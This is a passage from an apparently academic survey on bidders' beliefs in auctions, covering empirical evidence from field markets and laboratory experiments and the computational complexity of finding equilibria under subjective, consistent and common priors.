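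Dekel and colleagues accept that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, but they object to routinely combining different priors with Nash equilibrium. This objection is a problem for Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues' appeal to bidding history. In a new market, or one whose records few people have read, bidders may well have inconsistent beliefs about a rival's value, but they probably don't know the rival's bidding rule either. Once they have seen enough bids to predict how the rival bids, they have also seen enough to settle any disagreement that affects their own bids.

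## Evidence on the beliefs that bidders actually hold

Dekel and colleagues' argument implies that bidders who watch each other's bids for long enough should come to agree on everything that affects their own bids. This is hard to check against real auctions because researchers usually have records of the bids but not of the bidders' beliefs.

### What a bid reveals about beliefs

In a first-price auction, two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from [0,1]. An economist who sees one of them bid 0.4 can't tell whether that bidder has a value of 0.8 and accurate beliefs or, as in the earlier example, a value of 0.6 and the mistaken belief that values are below x with probability x².

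The value is also 0.6 if both bidders have accurate beliefs but dislike risk, with satisfaction proportional to the square root of the gain. A bid of b then wins with a probability proportional to b, so the bidder maximizes √(0.6 − b) × b by bidding 0.4. A cautious bidder bids more to improve the chance of winning, and we can't tell this from the bid of someone who expects a stronger rival. The same problem arose with the dealer whose money was more useful when rivals were weak, because we can infer only the combined effect of beliefs and preferences from choices.

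Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders can help test assumptions about beliefs. With three bidders, those who hold the x² belief bid four fifths of their value instead of two thirds. If the economist assumes accurate beliefs, the highest value recovered from the bids is 1.33 in the two-bidder auctions and 1.2 in the three-bidder auctions. These should be equal if the number of bidders is unrelated to the item's value, so the economist can tell that an assumption is wrong. If the economist uses the x² belief instead, both figures are 1.

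Serafin Grundl and Yu Zhu used this kind of variation in a 2015 working paper to separate bidders' values from their beliefs about values. In their illustrative application, they could not reject the hypothesis that beliefs were correct. But such a method tests for a mistake that all bidders share, which would make their beliefs inaccurate without making them inconsistent.

Variation in the number of bidders also doesn't separate mistaken beliefs from caution in this example. Against two rivals, the square-root bidders and the bidders with the x² belief both bid four fifths of their value, and their bids match for any number of rivals. Grundl and Zhu extended their method to risk-averse bidders by using a second kind of variation, in the volume for sale.

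### A new market for electricity services

National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity network, must keep the network's frequency close to 50 hertz. It pays power stations to be ready to raise or lower their output at short notice. The price was fixed until November 2005. From then on, each generating unit submitted a price once a month and received that price whenever National Grid used it, much as in a first-price auction.

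Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, followed 130 units owned by 29 firms through the market's first six years:

| Period | Average price per megawatt hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2005 to February 2007** | rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
| **March 2007 to May 2009** | fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | about £1 |
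| **June 2009 to October 2011** | stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | about £0.50 |

The variance of bids across units was roughly ten times larger in the first period than later. Three large stations began with bids so high that they got little business, while others started low and gradually raised their bids. Drax, the biggest seller, raised its bids sharply in late 2006, then lost business when two rivals cut theirs. At the end of 2007 it tried a higher price for exactly two months, then lowered it again when no rival followed.

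The firms already knew roughly how much of the service National Grid had to buy and what it cost them to provide. They didn't know how their rivals would bid or how strongly National Grid would react to prices. National Grid published the bids and the quantities, so all the firms could study the same record. Demand and the list of sellers were fairly stable for the first three and a half years, so Doraszelski and colleagues attribute the changes in bids to learning.

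Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2018) compared several models of how firms might learn to bid in the market where National Grid buys frequency response. In the second period, the models that predicted bids best assumed that firms expected their rivals to keep bidding as they had recently, and estimated National Grid's sensitivity to price from the data so far. These models predicted bids better than an equilibrium model in which all firms know the demand. In the last period, the equilibrium model did about as well as the best learning models.

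The bids came together, which fits the theory that a public record of bids removes the disagreements that matter for bidding, but this took three and a half to four years of monthly bids. Changes in firms' beliefs about their rivals and about demand can probably explain the convergence, but stable differences in cost can't.

The early dispersion is weaker evidence that the firms differed in opinion. Some firms submitted different bids for their own units, which can't reflect a disagreement between bidders. An experimenting firm also doesn't choose the bid it thinks is best for that month. The head of energy management at Drax said that "to some extent it was guess work", and some firms left their bids unchanged for many months. Doraszelski and colleagues didn't apply their learning models to the first period because they found the experiments hard to explain with those models. So the data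 are least informative about beliefs in the period when differences of opinion were most likely.

### Publishing a cost estimate

A change in what bidders know can show whether information affects their bids. Until November 1999, it was a felony for an Oklahoma official to disclose the state's cost estimate for a road project before the bids were opened. The state then changed its law in two steps, and from April 2000 any bidder could see the full estimate. Neighbouring Texas published its estimates throughout.

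De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of Public Information on Bidding in Highway Procurement Auctions*, compared more than 13,000 bids from Oklahoma and Texas between 1998 and 2003. They divided each bid by the state's estimate, then estimated the effect of Oklahoma's new policy as the change in this ratio in Oklahoma minus the change in Texas, controlling for the number of bidders, their distance from the project, local unemployment and other factors.

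Bids in Oklahoma fell by about 5% relative to Texas. The winning bids did not change by a statistically significant amount, so it isn't clear that the state saved money. Bids for bridges fell by 9.6%, while bids for asphalt paving did not change. The spread of bids within an auction also narrowed, most of all for bridges.

De Silva and colleagues attribute this to the bidders' uncertainty about costs. Repairing a bridge may involve bad soil or hidden damage, which would raise costs for any firm that got the job. Each firm has its own estimate of this shared cost, and in their model the true figure is the average of all the estimates. With four firms, each estimate has a weight of one quarter, which falls to one fifth if the state publishes an equally good estimate. The firms' private information then matters less, so they compete harder and their bids move closer together. Paving a road involves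 fewer surprises, and its costs vary mainly because of differences between the firms.

The result for bridges supports the idea that firms' beliefs about a project had differed partly because they had different information. It doesn't rule out differences of opinion, since shared evidence also brings optimists and pessimists closer together. It also concerns beliefs about a firm's own cost, so it reveals little about beliefs over a rival's private value.

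Another possible explanation is that publishing the estimate also showed firms which bids risked rejection, since Oklahoma could reject a winning bid more than 7% above it. The same rule applied to asphalt, where bids didn't change, but asphalt bids were less spread out to begin with.

De Silva, Kosmopoulou and Lamarche (2009), in *The effect of information on the bidding and survival of entrants*, observe that new firms in these auctions are typically less informed than established ones and bid more aggressively, which exposes them to losses. Lack of information alone doesn't easily explain this, because a firm that knows its rivals are better informed should worry that it will win mainly the jobs they have found to be expensive. New firms may be underestimating how much they don't know, or accepting losses to get started.

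### Bidding against oneself

Unlike field researchers, experimenters can control what a bidder could reasonably believe. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) did this in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* with a second-price auction between two people. Each saw a private number from 0 to 10, and the item was worth the higher of the two numbers to whoever won it.

The best bid is one's own number. Bidding lower can lose the item at a price below what it is certainly worth. Bidding higher wins additional auctions only at prices above that number, and the item can't be worth more than those prices if the rival never bids below the rival's own number. Many people still bid too high in such auctions and lose money, which economists call the winner's curse.

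Mistaken beliefs could explain overbidding. Suppose a bidder with the number 4 thinks the rival's bid has nothing to do with the rival's number. This bidder expects the item to be worth 5.9 on average, so 5.9 seems the best bid. If a rival with the number 3 reasons the same way and bids 5.5, the first bidder wins and pays 5.5 for an item worth 4.

Ivanov and colleagues call such beliefs "inconsistent" because they don't match how the opponents actually play. Harsanyi used the word differently. A bidder who misjudges a rival's bidding rule has an inaccurate belief whether or not the two share a common prior over their numbers. In this experiment, the odds of every number were the same for everybody.

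The subjects were 134 students at Ohio State University. In the first part, each played eleven auctions against other people, once with each number from 0 to 10, without feedback. In the second part, each played against a computer that copied the subject's own bids from the first part. Subjects who had bid too high therefore knew they were facing a rival who also bid too high. If their beliefs about the rival had caused their high bids, they should have lowered them.

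In the main version, 25 of 62 subjects bid too high most of the time in the first part. Only 6 of them later switched to bidding their number or less, and 14 went on bidding too high. These 14 showed no sign of lowering their bids and gave up an average of about $2.80 each, when the typical subject earned $18.53 in total. In a second version, the experimenters showed 46 subjects a list of their own earlier bids. Of the 18 who had bid too high, 10 continued to do so. In a third version, the rules barred 26 subjects from bidding below their number, which removed the usual reason for thinking that a high bid could be profitable. They bid too high at least as often as the others, and by almost the same amount.

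An economist who assumed that these people bid optimally given their beliefs would have inferred beliefs about the rival that most of them had little reason to hold. Ivanov and colleagues see three ways to defend a belief-based explanation. People may follow a rule of thumb, such as bidding what the item is worth on average given their own number, which produces the same bids as a mistaken belief. They may fail to connect a rival's bids with the rival's number, even when the rival bids as they themselves did earlier. Or they may understand the rival but not work out what winning implies about the item. The first and third are mistakes in reasoning rather than mistaken beliefs about the rival.

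The experiment covers only people's first attempts, without feedback, at bidding on an item whose value depends on what the rival knows. With private values, a bidder doesn't need to infer anything from winning. Ivanov and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Pevnitskaya that tried to separate the effects of mistaken beliefs, risk aversion and misjudged probabilities in first-price auctions with private values. All three seemed to play a part.

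### Asking bidders what they believe

The most direct way to learn what bidders believe is to ask them. *An Experimental Study on Sequential Auctions with Privately Known Capacities* (Corazzini, Galavotti and Valbonesi, 2019) reports on 8 sessions in Milan with 24 students each. In each of 15 rounds, two sellers competed in two successive auctions, where the lower bid won and the winner received that bid, up to 120. Each seller had one or two units to sell, at no cost, and knew only their own number. A seller with one unit who won the first auction had nothing left to sell in the second.

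The loser of the first auction therefore had to guess whether the winner had another unit. If the winner had none left, the loser was the only bidder in the second auction and could ask for the full 120. The instructions said that the draws were independent and gave the probability of having two units, which was 50% in two of the four versions and 75% in the others. So everybody had the same accurate prior, and anyone who departed from it without evidence was making an error.

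Between the two auctions, the sellers saw the winning bid and stated a probability that the other seller had started with two units. Corazzini and colleagues rewarded accuracy with lottery tickets. A seller who gave probability r to what turned out to be true won a small prize with probability 1 − (1 − r)². Someone who thinks the probability is 0.7 does best by saying 0.7, which wins the prize 79% of the time. Because there is only one prize, this holds for cautious people too. But the incentive is weak, because saying 0.5 instead would still win 75% of the time, and with a prize worth 40 euro cents, that would cost the seller only 1.6 cents on average.

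The stated beliefs were still related to bids, since in all four versions losers bid lower in the second auction if they thought the winner was more likely to have a second unit. This is reassuring, given that people's choices did not fit their stated beliefs in an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker that Ivanov and colleagues cite.

The beliefs were poor. Sellers with two units bid lower in the first auction, so a low winning bid suggested that the winner had two, but the losers' beliefs responded to the winning bid in only one of the four versions. When the chance of having two units was 75%, the average stated belief was about halfway between 50% and 75%. Corazzini and colleagues count a belief as correct if it put more than 50% on the truth. By that measure, 35% and 38% of beliefs were incorrect in the two versions with a 75% chance, compared with about 25% for someone who always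 repeated the odds from the instructions.

The losers learned little from losing, which is understandable because losing was weak evidence of how many units the winner had. In the version where the number of units mattered most, a seller with two units beat a seller with one about 61% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a one-unit seller who lost should have raised the probability that the winner had two units from 0.5 to only about 0.55.

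Winners with two units thought it less likely that the other seller had two, although the draws were independent. Corazzini and colleagues interpret this as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is more likely after heads. A referee suggested that the subjects might have misunderstood the instructions. If they thought that exactly three people in a group of six had two units, someone with two would correctly give another member a 2/5 probability of having two, and someone with one would give 3/5. These beliefs have a common prior in which the types are negatively correlated, and they would be accurate for the game the subjects thought they were playing. The answers alone can't show whether a subject reasoned badly or misunderstood the game.

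In an earlier experiment, Cason and colleagues (2011) also asked bidders for their beliefs between two procurement auctions. According to Corazzini and colleagues, the bidders changed their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

### Taste projection

The winners in Milan expected other people to be different from them. Psychologists have more often found the opposite bias, in which people think others' tastes are closer to their own than they are, as Lu and Zhang's buyers did. *Projection of Private Values in Auctions* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Pagnozzi and Rosato, 2021) calls this taste projection and works out how it affects bids.

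In their model, a bidder with value t believes a rival's value is α × t + (1 − α) × the rival's true value, where α runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for a bidder who thinks everybody has exactly the same taste. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1] and α is 1/3. A bidder with a value of 0.6 then believes that the rival's value is uniform between 0.2 and about 0.87. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, the equilibrium bid is the rival's average value given that it is below one's own. For this bidder, that average is halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, so she bids 0.4 instead of the 0.3 she would bid without projection. Projection is therefore a fourth possible explanation for the bid of 0.4 in the opening example.

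Bidders with low values also bid too much, even though they underestimate the rival's average value. A bidder with a value of 0.3 thinks the rival's value averages 0.43, when it really averages 0.5. But this bidder can profitably beat only rivals with lower values, and projection raises the bidder's estimates of those values towards 0.3. The bidder thinks they lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and so bids 0.2, when the correct bid is 0.15. In a second-price auction with private values, projection does not change bids.

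Under taste projection, as with correlated values, a bidder with a high value expects rivals to have high values, and the beliefs can be identical. In the hot-or-cold market, a bidder with a value of 0.9 gave the rival a 0.68 chance of also having 0.9, and a bidder with 0.8 gave the rival a 0.32 chance of having 0.9. Now suppose there is no hot or cold market, and each value is independently 0.9 or 0.8 with probability 1/2. Bidders with Lu and Zhang's version of the bias, at a strength of 0.36, will think that a share 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.68 of others have their own value. They hold the same beliefs as bidders in the hot-or-cold market, and pass the odds test with the same ratio of about 4.5.

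The two markets differ in how often the values occur together. In the hot-or-cold market, 68% of the rivals that a 0.9 bidder meets do have a value of 0.9. When values are independent, only half do, so the same 68% belief is wrong. An economist could find this error by comparing the beliefs with a record of both bidders' values, but not by testing the beliefs for a common prior.

A second difference is what bidders think about each other's beliefs. In the hot-or-cold market, a bidder with 0.9 knows that a rival with 0.8 sees the market differently. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues assume that projecting bidders don't know this. The bidder with 0.9 thinks everybody puts the probability at 0.68, the rival thinks everybody puts it at 0.32, and each thinks their own figure is common knowledge. Each wrongly believes that they share a prior, as the uninformed players do in the data-selling game.

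The evidence for projection comes from questionnaires and choice experiments rather than auctions. People's tendency to expect others to share their tastes could reflect information, since someone who doesn't know what other people like can reasonably treat their own taste as a sample of one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this isn't the full explanation. Krueger and Clement (1994) gave people information about others' preferences and found that they still weighted their own nearly twice as heavily as an anonymous stranger's. Engelmann and Strobel (2012) found that the bias remained when people had to make a small effort to see what others had chosen. In a survey on the American elections of 2008 and 2010, voters still overestimated support for their candidates after polls came out.

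Few studies test whether people who project their beliefs onto others know that others see things differently. Those that do, such as Egan, Merkle and Weber (2014), find that people greatly overestimate how many share their views about what others believe. A study of a related bias, in which people exaggerate how much others know about their private information, found that they were partly aware of the bias.

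Laboratory experimenters can rule out one of the four explanations for the bid of 0.4, because they assign the values and know whether the item is worth 0.8 or 0.6. Many have found that people bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium in first-price auctions with private values. John Kagel concluded in a 1995 survey that risk aversion alone can't account for this. To separate the other three explanations, experimenters could again add a third bidder. Someone with a value of 0.6 would then bid 0.467 under taste projection, and 0.48 with either the x² belief or the square-root attitude to risk. That difference would be hard to detect in people's bids, and asking bidders what they believe about their rivals would probably be quicker.

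## Computing equilibria under subjective, consistent and common priors

An economist who knows what bidders believe still has to work out how they will bid. This has taken a few lines of algebra for two bidders, but with many bidders sometimes no known method works. The difficulty depends partly on whether the beliefs have a common prior.

### Finding an equilibrium and checking one

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an auction, the input is the list of bidders, possible bids and beliefs. With a hundred bidders, a method that takes n² steps for n bidders needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

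Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy in this sense. The main work is to calculate a bidder's probability of winning with each bid, including the chance of winning a tie. With thirty rivals, there are over a billion ways to choose which of them tie. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues avoid listing them by adding one rival at a time and recording only how many have tied so far, which takes fewer than 500 numbers. For each bid, the expected gain is then a straight line in the bidder's value, and the best bid for any value is the one whose line is highest there. (The input has to list every possible bid. If it only describes them, say as all multiples of 2⁻⁵⁰, even finding one bidder's best reply can take an astronomical number of steps.)

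So it is easy to find one bidder's best rule given everyone else's rules. Finding an equilibrium is harder because all the rules must be best replies to one another at once, and replacing each rule in turn with its best reply may never end.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

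NP is a poor fit for finding an equilibrium that certainly exists, because the answer to the yes-or-no question of whether there is one is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD in 1994 for searches of this kind. Its basic problem is to find the end of a path in a network of one-way paths too large to draw, given the place where the path begins. The path must end somewhere, but following it there might take longer than the age of the universe. A problem is in PPAD if it can be turned into this path problem, and PPAD-complete if the path problem can also be turned into it. Finding a Nash equilibrium in general games is PPAD-complete. Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack a fast method, but most computer scientists believe it, and a fast method would also break some assumptions that cryptographers rely on.

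### An equilibrium that is an irrational number

Even a simple auction can have an equilibrium that cannot be written exactly using fractions. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an example with three bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and who can bid only 0 or 1/2. In equilibrium, each bidder bids 1/2 when their value is above an irrational cut-off a, and 0 otherwise.

A bid of 0 wins only if both rivals also bid 0 and the draw goes the right way, which has probability a²/3. A bid of 1/2 wins outright if both rivals bid 0, half the time if one of them bids 1/2, and a third of the time if both do:

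a² + ½ × 2a(1 − a) + ⅓(1 − a)² = (1 + a + a²)/3.

A bidder whose value is exactly a must be indifferent between the two bids, so

a × a²/3 = (a − ½) × (1 + a + a²)/3.

When we multiply out, the a³ terms cancel and leave a² + a − 1 = 0. The positive solution is a = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The bidders can't use different cut-offs in equilibrium, because subtracting one bidder's condition from another's gives a product that is zero only if their cut-offs are equal. This is therefore the only equilibrium, and its cut-off is irrational although every number in the description of the auction is a simple fraction.

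Computer scientists therefore usually look for an ε-equilibrium, in which no bidder can gain more than ε by switching bids. If all three bidders round the cut-off to 0.6, a bidder with a value just above 0.6 bids 1/2 and expects to gain 0.065, but would expect to gain 0.072 by bidding 0. No bidder with another value would gain more by switching, so a cut-off of 0.6 gives an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.007.

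Bidders in an ε-equilibrium have little to gain from switching rules, but their rules may still be far from those of any exact equilibrium. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP in 2010 for problems whose exact solutions may involve irrational numbers. For auctions, the FIXP version of the problem amounts to finding rules close to those of an exact equilibrium.

### Existence without a common prior

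An auction with finitely many types and bids always has an equilibrium, with or without a common prior. This follows from Selten's version of the game. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove the same for continuous values, if the set of bids is finite and each bidder's prior for each rival's value is a continuous distribution. In the equilibrium they find, bidders never randomize or bid more than their value, and a higher value never leads to a lower bid.

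Such a rule consists of a few cut-offs, one for each step up to a higher bid. The proof compares, for a bidder exactly at a cut-off, the expected gains from the bids on either side of it. If the lower bid is better, the cut-off moves up by the difference, and if the higher bid is better, it moves down. In the three-bidder example, the new cut-off is

a + (1 − a − a²)/6.

Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.542, then 0.569, and after ten moves 0.617. A set of cut-offs that doesn't move is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that one exists, because the moves depend continuously on the cut-offs and never leave the set of permitted rules. The argument doesn't require a common prior, because no step involves comparing one bidder's prior with another's.

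The cut-offs converge in this example, but Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that. It shows that a fixed point exists without giving a practical way to reach it.

### How differences of opinion make the problem hard

In 2021, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues proved that, in their model of subjective priors, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete. Finding an ε-equilibrium is hard even with five possible bids and very simple distributions, and even for some fixed ε, so the difficulty doesn't come only from requiring high precision.

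The proof uses bidders to carry out calculations. With all amounts multiplied by 5, values run from 0 to 5 and the bids are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each bidder represents a number x between 0 and 1 by switching from a bid of 1 to a bid of 2 at the value 2⅓ + x/3. For example, a bidder who switches at 2.4 represents 0.2.

Suppose Bob has to copy Ann's number. Bob thinks Ann's value is equally likely to be about 1.6, somewhere between 2⅓ and 2⅔, or about 3.4. He is certain that everybody else's value is below 1, so he expects them all to bid 0. If Ann switches at 2.4, Bob expects her to bid 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. For him, a bid of 1 then wins with probability 0.2 and a bid of 2 with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. He is indifferent when

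0.2(v − 1) = 0.7(v − 2),

which gives v = 2.4. Bob switches at the same value as Ann and so stands for the same number.

With other beliefs, a bidder will double a rival's number, subtract it from 1, or combine the numbers x and y of two rivals into (x + 1)(y + 1)/4. These operations are enough to build a generalized circuit, a network of arithmetic steps in which later results feed back into earlier steps. Finding numbers that approximately satisfy every step of such a circuit is PPAD-complete. A fast way of finding auction equilibria would therefore also solve this problem quickly.

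The machine works only if Bob's bid depends on Ann's but hers does not depend on his. Otherwise, copying Ann's number would change it. Ann ignores Bob's bid because she is certain that his value is below 1. Another bidder, Cat, may need to copy Bob's number, and she is certain that his value is above 1.5. Because Ann and Cat can hold these opposite beliefs, any number of bidders can copy Bob without affecting Ann's bid. If all three had a common prior with independent values, Ann and Cat would have the same distribution for Bob's value, and Ann would have to allow for his bids.

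These are extreme differences of opinion. Ann gives probability zero to something Cat thinks is certain, so even Lipman's construction could not represent their disagreement as a difference of information. The proof shows that some auctions with subjective priors are hard, but it doesn't show that auctions with mild disagreements are hard.

The difficulty of computing equilibria also depends on the number of bidders. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues find ε-equilibria in polynomial time, even with subjective priors, when the numbers of bidders and bids are fixed and the distributions are piecewise polynomial. Their method tries every assignment of the cut-offs to pieces of the distributions and solves a system of polynomial inequalities for each. With one cut-off per bidder and ten pieces, there are 1,000 cases for three bidders and 10³⁰ for thirty.

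### Chen and Peng's tie-breaking rule

*On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Chen and Peng that does not rely on differences of opinion. They showed that finding an ε-equilibrium is still PPAD-hard when all bidders have the same independent prior for each rival. However, the result depends on an unusual tie-breaking rule, which is part of the input and need not treat tied bidders equally.

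When every tied bidder has the same chance of winning, Chen and Peng give a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which finds an ε-equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed ε, although the time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. But with subjective priors, the problem is PPAD-hard for some fixed ε. So if PPAD-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, letting bidders differ in opinion can make even an approximate equilibrium hard to find.

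The scheme starts by discarding most of the possible bids. Suppose bids can be any number of cents up to a dollar, and the scheme keeps only the multiples of ten. If nobody can gain by switching to another multiple of ten, nobody can gain more than nine cents by switching to any other bid, because the next multiple of ten above that bid wins at least as often and costs at most nine cents more.

### Values that come in steps

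If both values and bids are discrete, there may be no equilibrium unless bidders randomize. Suppose two bidders each have a value of 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, independently, and bids are multiples of 0.1. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. If a bidder with value 1 expects a rival with value 1 to bid 0.1, the best bid is 0.2. Against 0.2 it is 0.3, and so on up to 0.5. But outbidding a rival who bids 0.5 gains only 0.4, while a bid of 0.1, which wins only when the rival's value is 0, gains ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. The best reply to 0.5 is therefore 0.1, and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed bids is stable, even though the bidders have a common prior and identical distributions.

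Selten's version of the game therefore guarantees only a mixed equilibrium, in which bidders may choose their bids at random. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with subjective priors, deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium, one without randomizing, is NP-complete, and finding a mixed one is PPAD-complete. Both problems remain hard for approximate equilibria with some fixed ε.

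They also connect these auctions with the continuous ones. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.2 in 30% of sales and 0.3 in the rest. If the value is instead spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.81, the bidder can bid 0.2 when it falls below 0.803 and 0.3 otherwise. Rivals face the same chances as before, but the bidder no longer randomizes, because small private differences in value determine the bid. A mixed equilibrium with discrete values thus corresponds to a pure one with continuous values, and results about one carry over to the other.

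For bidders whose values are independent draws from the same distribution, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an approximation scheme for mixed equilibria in which all bidders follow the same rule. They also find exact correlated equilibria in polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a set of bids from a known distribution and privately recommends one to each bidder, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. "Correlated" refers to the recommended bids, not to the bidders' values.

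### Hardness when bidders differ only in information

The 2021 paper ended with a question about priors that are subjective but consistent. In the 2025 paper, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues recognized this as the case of correlated values and proved that, when those values are discrete, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard. This was the first such result that did not rely on differences of opinion or a special rule for ties.

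The proof again uses bidders to carry out a computation, this time evaluating a logical formula. Values are 0, 23/64 or 1, and bids are 0, 1/7, 2/7 or 3/7. A bidder who bids 1/7 at the middle value and 2/7 at the top value represents "false", and one who bids 2/7 and 3/7 represents "true". Nobody can be certain of something that another bidder considers impossible, so the bidders need a different reason to ignore most of their rivals. The common prior provides one by giving positive probability only to combinations in which at most two or three bidders, all from the same step of the formula, have positive values.

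But influence still runs both ways, because when Ann and Bob both have positive values, each competes with the other. The prior therefore makes later steps much rarer than earlier ones. The combinations that handle negation have less than 2% of the weight of the main ones for the formula's variables, the next layer has less than 1% of the weight of the negations, and so on. When a bidder who copies one rival and is copied by another sees a positive value, they are almost sure to be facing the rival they copy. The chance of facing the other is too small to change their best bid. The last layer contains small auctions with no pure equilibrium unless their part of the formula is true, so the whole auction has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula.

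Even when every disagreement comes from information, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can be hard, which partly answers the question about consistent priors. The proof needs a very small ε, which shrinks as the formula grows. It leaves open how hard it is to find mixed equilibria with discrete values or pure equilibria with continuous values. The layered construction works for a formula because a formula runs in one direction, from its variables to its answer. It doesn't carry over to the circuits used in PPAD proofs, because these loop back on themselves and a step in a loop would have to be rarer than itself.

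Chen and colleagues settled the question of mixed equilibria in October 2026 by showing that finding an ε-equilibrium with correlated values is PPAD-complete for some fixed ε, even with only three possible bids, 0, 1/5 and 2/5. They start from a simpler game in which everybody's value is fixed and known. All bidders choose their bids, and then a small, randomly selected group competes with those bids in a first-price auction.

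In this game a bidder can copy another without influencing them. Suppose Ann's value is 4, Bob's is 2, and each can bid 0 or 1. Two of the possible auctions include both of them, one with nobody else and one with two others who always bid 0. Consider what Ann gains by bidding 1 instead of 0:

| | Ann and Bob alone | With two others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob bids 0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Bob bids 1** | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

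We can add three auctions in which Ann is the only bidder. Bidding 1 instead of 0 costs her 1 in each, which brings her total gain from bidding 1 to zero. If all five auctions are equally likely, Ann is indifferent between the two bids whatever Bob does. But Bob's extra gain from bidding 1 in the two shared auctions is 0.5 if Ann bids 0 and 1 if she bids 1, so he still responds to her bid. By adding another bidder, Chen and colleagues arrange auctions in which Bob bids 1 about as often as Ann does, while she remains indifferent whatever he does.

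Bob then represents Ann's number in the later steps that use it. Those steps affect him, but the copying auctions have so much more weight that he mostly follows Ann. This takes only two levels of weight instead of an endless series, so the circuit can contain loops.

Chen and colleagues turn the game into an auction with correlated values by raising the values and bids of the chosen group by 1 and giving everyone else a value of 0. A bidder with a positive value knows that one of their groups was chosen but not which one. The bidders' beliefs differ only because of information, so consistency by itself doesn't make equilibria easier to find.

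The 2025 paper had already shown that a method for finding monotone pure equilibria with continuous values, where higher values never lead to lower bids, would also find mixed equilibria with discrete values. The new hardness result therefore also applies to finding monotone pure equilibria with continuous values. But monotone equilibria may not exist when values are correlated arbitrarily. In an example from Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, two bidders' values are equally likely to be 0 and 1, 1/2 and 1/2, or 1 and 0, and bids are multiples of 0.1. A bidder with value 1 knows that the rival's value is 0 and bids 0.1. In a monotone equilibrium, a bidder with value 1/2 could then bid no more than 0.1. But that bidder knows that the rival's value is also 1/2, and each would gain by raising the bid to 0.2.

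### Correlated values that are easier to handle

Affiliation rules out this example because its two values move in opposite directions. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give approximation schemes for affiliated values when the number of bidders is fixed or all bidders are symmetric. These schemes also begin by discarding most of the bids.

Another of their methods instead treats bids as continuous. For symmetric bidders, the computer can then use Milgrom and Weber's formula and round its bids to the permitted ones. The rounding does little harm if the permitted bids are close together and no combination of values is too unlikely. With n bidders, steps smaller than 1/n² of the highest possible value are enough. For ten bidders and a highest value of one dollar, that means steps under one cent. Since real auctions usually have many more permitted bids than bidders, this method is closer to being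 usable by an auction platform than solving large systems of inequalities.

### Independent private values

In the remaining case, the standard model, an equilibrium is easy to compute if all the bidders' values have the same distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time method for continuous values and a fixed list of bids. Its running time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy.

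Their method guesses one number, the expected gain U of a bidder with the highest possible value, and works out the cut-offs from the top down. In the three-bidder auction with bids of 0 and 1/2, a bidder with value 1 who bids 1/2 gains (1 + a + a²)/6, where a is the cut-off between the two bids. A guess of U = 0.35 therefore implies a cut-off of about 0.66. A bidder at that cut-off is indifferent between the two bids only if everybody with a value below about 0.10 stays out of the auction. Nobody does, so the guess is too high. With U = 0.32, the cut-off is about 0.58, and a bidder there would prefer to bid 0 even if nobody stayed out, so the guess is too low. Repeatedly halving the interval between the guesses leads to U = 1/3, where nobody has to stay out and the cut-off is irrational, about 0.618.

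The method relies on all bidders using the same cut-offs, so that a single number determines every cut-off. If one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and another's on [0,2], their cut-offs differ, and guessing one number is no longer enough. Any proof that equilibria are hard to compute in the standard model must therefore involve bidders with different distributions.

Nobody has found such a proof, or a fast and precise method for such bidders. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the case of independent private values as "wide open". Chen and Peng's scheme already finds an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε, so the open question is how quickly the running time grows as ε shrinks. The 2021 proof that the problem belongs to PPAD covers this case, because a common prior is a special case of subjective ones. The problem could still be PPAD-complete or solvable in polynomial time.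 Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues suggest that it might belong to a smaller class between polynomial time and PPAD, which contains the PPAD problems that can also be solved by repeatedly improving a candidate answer until no small change helps.
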